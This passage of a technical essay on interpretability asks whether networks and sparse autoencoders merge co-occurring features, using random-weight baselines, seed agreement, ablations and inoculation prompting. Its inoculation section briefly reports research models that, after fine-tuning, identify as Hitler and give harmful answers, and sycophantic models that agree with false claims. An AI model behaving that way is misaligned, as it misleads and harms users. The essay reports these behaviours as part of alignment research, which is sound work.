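The interpretability score also barely changed with SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, the researchers trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and only four latents active at a time. They reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, but their explanations scored about the same.

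Some simple algebra shows how a random network can preserve structure in its input. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The multiplication changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so features that occurred together before it still do. An SAE with too few latents could therefore hedge on a random network much as it does on a trained one. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could also make their inputs look sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

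Their examples include latents that seem to stand for two unrelated tokens. The explanation of one latent in the trained model covers "security" and "oz", and that of another in the fully randomised model covers "Pul", as in "Pulitzer", and "Looking". Producing such a latent therefore doesn't require training the language model. A few examples can't show whether training makes such latents more or less common, but counting them in both models would give a direct baseline for mergers.

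### How abstract a feature is

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have features that go beyond single words. To test this, they looked at how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens in its top examples. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. If its activation is spread equally over eight tokens, its entropy is three bits.

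Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise, because most latents there still responded to one or a few tokens. The paper shows 16 randomly chosen latents from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, with entropy on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1. The six from layers 0 to 8 have an average entropy of 0.09 and an average interpretability score of 0.92. The ten from layers 12 to 28 average 0.47 for entropy and 0.81 for interpretability. The sample is small, but it suggests that average interpretability scores can hide what training adds because broader features are harder to explain.

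One of the later latents fired in five texts, all about Procter & Gamble. Its explanation described only "short sequences of characters" that looked like fragments of words, and scored 0.71. A reader can easily see the common theme, so a modest score can reflect a poor explanation instead of a meaningless latent.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control also had high entropy, because its latents fired on many different tokens with no pattern. Unlike the control, the trained model had some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score.

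Even together, entropy and explanation scores can't distinguish an abstract feature from a merger of separate ones. A latent that fires equally on the words "bell" and "bark" has an entropy of one bit, compared with zero for a latent that fires on "bark" alone. The explanation "bells and barks" could also easily score well. The merged latent would therefore look more abstract than the separate one.

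### Tests that trained models pass more clearly

Other tests show a clearer difference between trained and random networks, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. They suggest that language is different because words are already sparse and meaningful before the network processes them. A chess idea such as a knight fork depends on how several pieces relate, so a detector for single inputs won't find it.

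*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most tests that use labelled concepts. The gap was especially clear in sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept, and in spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents can stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted association. Spurious correlation removal is closely related to merging, because deleting a latent that mixes the wanted and unwanted features damages both.

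However, the random model scored higher on a test of how selectively an SAE can disrupt one concept's classifier. That test measures changes relative to each model's starting accuracy, which is usually lower in a random model. *SAEBench* therefore warns against comparing such scores across models.

A method that does without SAEs also separates the two. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, using a score where 0.5 is chance:

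| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Features scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The random models still score well above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. A search without labels found one candidate feature among 600 in the three random models, and that feature grouped unrelated tokens such as "widely", "installed" and "EqualTo". The comparison uses one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the scores for random models vary.

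### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the language model tests whether its training produced a feature. Another kind of baseline keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. This tests whether a high score requires the SAE to have learned good directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
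- A frozen encoder keeps its random patterns of response, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

On Gemma-2-2B, the main scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test measures how well one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language Parisians speak.

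The headline figures take the best baseline for each test. These are the full results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

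No baseline matches full training on every measure. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. With the decoder completely frozen it was about 0.56. The good editing score may therefore depend on what the soft-frozen decoder was able to learn.

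Probing is more vulnerable to chance because it picks the best latent from a large dictionary. If a random latent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of tracking a concept well, an SAE with 128 latents would have about a 1% chance of containing such a latent, while one with 73,728, the number used here, would almost certainly contain one. The latents are still computed from a trained model's activations, so a good score can show that the model separates the concept even if the SAE hasn't learned to.

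The editing results for other layers and models are less informative. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. It scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. These similar scores probably mean that none of the SAEs edited facts well.

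Across all layers and models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The other 19 comparisons of probing and editing don't show that performance was equal, because each condition had only three random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

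Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found image-based scores that distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one. One score compares when latents fire with human labels, such as a bird's breast pattern. Another measures whether the matched latents respond when an image is edited to change only that property. The first score was clearly lower for the untrained SAE, and the second was almost zero. But a common measure of whether each latent responds to similar images hardly differed, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE.

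The label-matching score of untrained SAEs rose with the number of latents, as expected if larger SAEs contain more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score at each size. After this correction, the larger TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents per input, still matched bird labels better but responded less reliably to the edits.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

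Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each input contained about 20 features, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and activated the correct number on average. The features occurred independently, so correlation between them can't explain the SAEs' errors.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The three other SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

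The researchers then gave the features more realistic frequencies, from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features.

Feature frequencies help explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is so poor. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–60% of feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data by representing these features well and approximating the rest with mixtures. It could lack a latent for a rare combination of features with little effect on its reconstruction score.

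TopK's advantage did not carry over to the language model, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with full training. In a separate synthetic test with correlated features, a Matryoshka SAE explained 84% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.375. For TopK, the figures were 95% and 0.825.

### Agreement between random seeds

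A third check is to train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, or seeds, and see which latents recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise their overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

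SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents on Llama-3-8B, where each had about 131,000, and 42% on Pythia-160M, where each had about 33,000. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good explanations, so an interpretable latent can depend on the seed. For example, the explanation of a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865.

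*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. These SAEs had only 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs agree more. The matching rule was also easier to satisfy because it compared only decoder directions.

The latents that recurred in at least 95% of runs accounted for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of these stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5% of runs. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger set fires about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing it still damaged reconstruction much less. Explanations of the unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of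 words, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases.

Comparing latents across seeds can expose problems that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that automatic methods can produce plausible explanations even for latents from random models, so a latent that looks interpretable may not recur with another seed. The frozen decoders, for example, scored well on several tests but would fail this one because their random directions would differ with each seed. Even if two soft-frozen latents from different seeds moved as far as they could towards the same feature, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

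A latent that doesn't recur across runs isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same subspace (a limited set of dimensions). The SAEs apparently captured the same region of activity but divided it along different axes. In a synthetic test, the SAEs also recovered the subspace containing the true features but not the individual features. If an SAE merges two elements into one latent with one seed and separates them with another, the merger therefore more likely comes from the SAE than from the model.

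Agreement is weaker evidence in the other direction, because hedging can lead SAEs to the same mixture from every seed.

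## Tests that break the co-occurrence

The most direct way to test whether two elements share a unit is to separate them and see what changes. An analyst can present one element without the other, remove or amplify the unit inside the network, or break the co-occurrence in the training data and retrain the model.

### One element at a time

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in eight regions of a picture. The two found horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks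 pictures with horses above those without, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The researchers then made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each answer. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a printed source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, where the horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

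The researchers tested the tag's effect by editing two pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". So the Fisher vector classifier needed the tag to recognise the horse in the first picture, and the tag alone was enough to make it answer "horse" in the second.

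The classifier's "horse" output is therefore a merged unit, but it must respond to more than the tag. Four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so a classifier that recognised only the tag would have an average precision far below 80%. The researchers grouped the heatmaps automatically and found four patterns: a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other surroundings of a riding event. An edit tests the classifier's reliance on only one of these patterns.

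Unedited pictures can also separate two elements. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the network still detected evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly credit the network's earlier training on ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and a type of horse. That training gave it many examples of horse-like animals in pictures where the PASCAL VOC tag could not help identify them.

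### Edits unlike anything in training

No training picture had the tag on a car, and an edit like this can mislead in two ways. First, the edit itself may affect the result. Muting the bark in a clip of a bell and a bark leaves a sudden stretch of complete silence, and either the silence or the missing bark could lower the unit's response. To help tell which, an analyst could mute an equally long stretch that contains neither sound, or use the 40 real clips with a bell alone. The two image classifiers provide a similar check, since removing the tag hardly affected the network and so can't have made the picture unrecognisable.

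Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Some of that effect could come from the new borders being unfamiliar, and changing the padding on other kinds of picture would test this.

The second problem arises when the elements never occurred apart in training. Suppose a unit's output is

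aA + bB

where A and B are the strengths of the bell and the bark, and the output should be 1 when both are present at full strength. If A and B are always equal in training, the examples only require that a + b = 1. Gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays as it was at the start. Weights that start at 0.9 and −0.3 end at 1.1 and −0.1.

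This unit outputs 1.1 for a bell alone and −0.1 for a bark alone, but the difference comes entirely from its random starting weights, and another training run could give the opposite result. An analyst who saw only these outputs might wrongly conclude that the unit had learned to detect bells. The same caution applies to the results Beguš got by setting the speech generator's variables far beyond their training values.

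### Removing or amplifying a unit

An analyst can also change the unit instead of the input. If removing the unit affects only one of the two elements, the unit probably doesn't represent both. Marks and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to remove gender from a classifier that was supposed to identify professions.

In Sparse Feature Circuits, Marks et al. used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of the language model Pythia-70M and found 67 SAE latents that affected the classifier's answers. After reading the texts on which each latent fired most strongly, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set those to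 zero.

The paper reports how often the classifier's answer matched the profession (p) and how often it matched the answer that gender alone would suggest (g). These two figures also give its accuracy on each half of the test set. For biographies that follow the training pattern, accuracy is p + g − ½. For those that break it, accuracy is p − g + ½. The last two columns come from this calculation:

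| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on male professors and female nurses | Accuracy on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

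The original classifier had learned gender and profession almost as one feature. Removing the latents separated them. Accuracy on biographies that follow the training pattern fell by about seven points, to the level of a classifier trained on balanced biographies. This is roughly the loss expected from no longer using gender to predict profession, so the removed latents can't have carried much information about profession itself. The merger was in the classifier, because the language model had represented gender and profession separately enough for the removal to work.

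The separation wasn't complete. After the removal, one of the four groups was still at 76.0%, and retraining then raised the lowest figure to 89.0%. The neurons did much worse, even though the researchers used gender labels from the balanced set to help choose them. That fits the idea that single neurons often mix several features.

The value used to replace a removed unit's activation also matters. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero is not unusual for the network, although setting 55 to zero at once may be unusual. A neuron may rarely be zero, so fixing it at zero could produce activations that later layers never received in training. Marks and colleagues set the neurons to their average values instead.

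The spurious correlation removal test in *SAEBench* is an automated form of this method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version that uses a probe trained to detect gender, instead of human judgement, to choose which latents to remove. The score is the profession classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same test to groups of SAEs. A low score could mean that the latents mix gender with profession, or that gender is spread over more latents than the test removes. Removing more latents should raise the score only in the second case.

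Other studies have repeated the experiment with different tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from SAEs specialised for the subject. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from three language models, using automatically ranked latents. Profession accuracy was similar to that of the original method, and gender predictions were near chance. But all these results concern gender and profession in the same collection. Ordinary text has many female professors and male nurses, so a language model has many chances to learn the two separately. A pair of attributes that rarely occur separately would be a harder test.

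When removing a unit affects both elements, the two may share that unit, or the network may use one to infer the other. For example, the bag-of-words autoencoder used "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas". Presenting each word alone can help distinguish the two cases.

In an amplification test, researchers turn up one element and check whether the other appears too. In the "pit" and "spit" generator, Beguš could make the [s] louder by raising certain variables. English speakers release a puff of air after the [p] in "pit", but a much shorter one in "spit", so an [s] comes with a short puff. The generator mostly followed this pattern. But it sometimes produced an [s] with a longer puff than in any training recording with an [s], so it had not completely tied the two together. Beguš compares this to the speech of young children, who make the same mistake. Some of these outputs could be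 errors by an imperfect generator.

### New combinations

A unit can pass these tests and still fail when a familiar element appears with a new partner. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations, and three sounds have these directions:

- bark: (1, 0)
- bell: (0, 1)
- footsteps: (−0.6, −0.8)

In the training clips, barks occur with bells and bells occur with footsteps, but barks never occur with footsteps. A linear probe has to detect barks louder than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can do this perfectly on the training clips using only the first coordinate, which equals the loudness of the bark if there is one and is zero or negative otherwise.

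In a new clip, a bark and footsteps both have a loudness of 0.8. The first coordinate is now 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probe fails to detect the bark. If the loudness of each sound is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right on about 71% of these new clips, compared with 50% for guessing.

The bark can still be recovered from the network's activations, which are (0.32, −0.64). If at most two of these sounds are present, and neither in a negative amount, only 0.8 of a bark plus 0.8 of footsteps gives those values. An analyst who knew the three directions could find this combination by searching, although no single linear probe works on all the clips.

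Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on synthetic activations with 50 to 10,000 features. One target feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. They compared sparse coding, which searches for the best small set of features for each input separately, with linear probes and SAEs.

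With the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate at every size. When it had to learn them, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe.

To find out why, the researchers kept the SAEs' learned directions and replaced each encoder with the search. The average correlation between the recovered and true strengths stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4 for most SAEs, while sparse coding with its own learned directions reached about 0.75 to 0.95. The main problem was therefore that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. TopK SAEs were an exception with 100 features, where their directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones.

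Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose learning the directions through sparse coding and then searching for the features in each input. With 5,000 features, this method also learned poor directions (a cosine of only about 0.25), so it isn't yet a solution for large models. They call learning the directions at that scale the main open problem.

The researchers also tried the method on real language models, using eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma-2-2B it averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for TopK SAEs and 95.6% for linear probes. These datasets contain ordinary combinations of features, and the researchers note that no public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well any of the methods handles new combinations in a language model. The synthetic results show that a probe or SAE can fail on a new combination even when the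 network's activations still distinguish the features, so such a failure doesn't prove that the network merged them.

### Rebalancing the training data

The last row of the profession table shows the effect of rebalancing the training set. A classifier trained on a language model's activations for only male professors and female nurses relied heavily on gender, and its accuracy on female professors and male nurses was 24.5%. The same kind of classifier, given the same model's activations but trained on all four groups, hardly relied on gender, and its accuracy on those two groups was 93.6%. This is strong evidence that the co-occurrence in the first training set caused the merger.

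The comparison retrained only the classifier, not the language model, so the result doesn't show how the model's features would change if its training text were balanced. The edited month counts also suggest that removing joint mentions alone might not be enough.

### Changing the context instead

Researchers can also leave the training answers unchanged and add a prompt that accounts for one of the two elements. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in both Spanish and capitals.

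They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, and left the instruction out of the test. This model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

Training a language model raises the probability of the training answer, and the push toward a choice with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If the model has a 1% chance of choosing Spanish without the instruction, the push toward Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction raises that chance to 99%, the push falls to 0.01. The capitals are still unlikely with the instruction, so training still teaches the model to use them.

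Tan and colleagues similarly propose that making a trait less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model in general. In a separate experiment with insecure code, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but a similar prompt that left it out did not. They also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than the direct instruction about capitals.

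Every fine-tuning example had both traits, so the answers alone gave the model no way to tell them apart. The prompt could separate them only because the model had already learned Spanish and capitals separately in earlier training. The method's success is therefore evidence that a model has separable features, but the method may not work on two traits that the model has never encountered apart.

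### Side effects of inoculation

A trait suppressed by inoculation can return under different prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models whose fine-tuning leads them to identify as Hitler and sometimes give harmful answers. In one test, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but the rate rose to 13% under some other prompts, which a test with only one prompt would have missed.

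The wanted trait can also weaken. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this didn't happen in Qwen. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers one explanation. If every training example has the same prompt, a model can learn to show either trait only when that prompt is present. Removing the prompt then weakens both traits, even if the prompt is unrelated to them. A fair test therefore needs a second model trained with a fixed prompt about something else. Riché and Warncke found that varying the prompt's wording restored the wanted trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

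In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added examples in which the wanted trait appears alone. In their six experiments, 95% of the original training examples had both traits and 5% had only the wanted one. They repeated the 5% until it made up a quarter of the training data, gave those examples varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and used the inoculation prompt only on the rest. They call this stratified inoculation.

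The method reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation in all six experiments, and on average it preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the few clean examples reduced the unwanted trait about as much as making 25% or 50% of the data clean without repetition. But replacing some of the clean examples with ones that had both traits led to much more of the unwanted trait in the test.

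*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several of these methods on one task with three models. Leakage measures how strongly the unwanted trait appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it, from 0 to 1, and retention measures how much of the wanted trait remains:

| Training | Qwen: leakage / retention | Gemma: leakage / retention | OLMo: leakage / retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 / 89.7% | 0.769 / 94.5% | 0.425 / 49.5% |
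| Ordinary inoculation | 0.285 / 19.3% | 0.194 / 14.3% | 0.424 / 25.8% |
| Inoculation with varied wording | 0.645 / 71.7% | 0.220 / 23.2% | 0.564 / 45.2% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 / 96.2% | 0.124 / 77.0% | 0.244 / 48.5% |

The two traits are separable, at least in Qwen, where stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait further than ordinary inoculation did and kept almost all of the wanted one. Ordinary inoculation greatly reduced both traits in Qwen and Gemma, which on its own could suggest that they share a feature. In OLMo, it nearly halved the wanted trait and did not reduce the unwanted one.

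Some traits may be harder to separate. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite work by Wichers and others in which inoculating a model against playfulness also made it harder for the model to learn empathy. The two traits may share features, but the fixed prompt could also be responsible. Suppressing one behaviour doesn't guarantee that a better one replaces it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with false claims rarely corrected them.

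### Retraining the speech generator

The same approach could test why the speech generator grouped "dark" with the [s] words. Beguš's paper doesn't include such a retraining, since it analyses only one fiwGAN trained on the eight words.

A quick first test would need no retraining. The Q-network estimates the generator's code from audio, so one could give it real recordings of "dark" with and without the [s]-like noise. If the first variable represents [s], the estimate for that variable should be closer to "on" for the recordings with the noise. However, the Q-network was trained only on generated clips, and real recordings may differ enough to make its estimates unreliable.

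The main experiment would retrain the generator without the noisy recordings. If 27% of the 644 recordings of "dark" are noisy, as in the first 100, that means removing about 174. But this also leaves fewer recordings of "dark", so the experiment needs other training sets of the same size:

| Training set | Recordings of "dark" | Share with [s]-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 644 | 27% |
| Noisy recordings removed | 470 | 0% |
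| Random recordings removed | 470 | 27% |
| Same number of clean recordings removed | 470 | 37% |

The result to measure is how often "dark" shares a variable setting with "ask", "greasy" and "suit" in the runs where those three words share one. By chance, "dark" would be the fourth word in one run out of five. It doesn't matter which of the three variables the words share, because the variables can swap roles between runs. The possible explanations make different predictions:

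- If the noise caused the grouping, "dark" should join the other three in more than 20% of these runs with the original recordings, more often still when the share of noisy ones rises to 37%, and in about 20% when there are none.
- If the grouping was an accident, the figure should be about 20% for all four training sets.
- If some other property of "dark" caused it, such as its vowel or its length, the figure should be above 20% and about the same for all four sets.

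Retraining just once would be misleading, because "dark" would leave the group four times out of five even if the noise had no effect, and this would look like proof that the noise had caused the grouping. Distinguishing a true rate of 50% from 20% would take about 40 suitable runs for each training set, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the three [s] words share a setting in 43% of runs, as chance predicts, getting 40 suitable runs would take about 90 runs for each set.

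The generated clips would provide a second test. If invented words like "start" are blends of words with similar codes, they should appear whenever the codes for "dark" and "suit" differ in only one variable, with or without the noisy recordings. If they depend on the noise, removing those recordings should make them rarer, even when the two codes still differ in only one variable.

The noisy recordings may also come disproportionately from certain speakers, such as those who talk quickly. Removing these recordings would change the mix of voices as well as the noise, so the randomly removed recordings should match the noisy ones in dialect and speaking rate. Cutting the noise off the end of each recording would keep all the speakers, but some clips of "dark" would end abruptly, and the generator could learn the cut as a property of the word.
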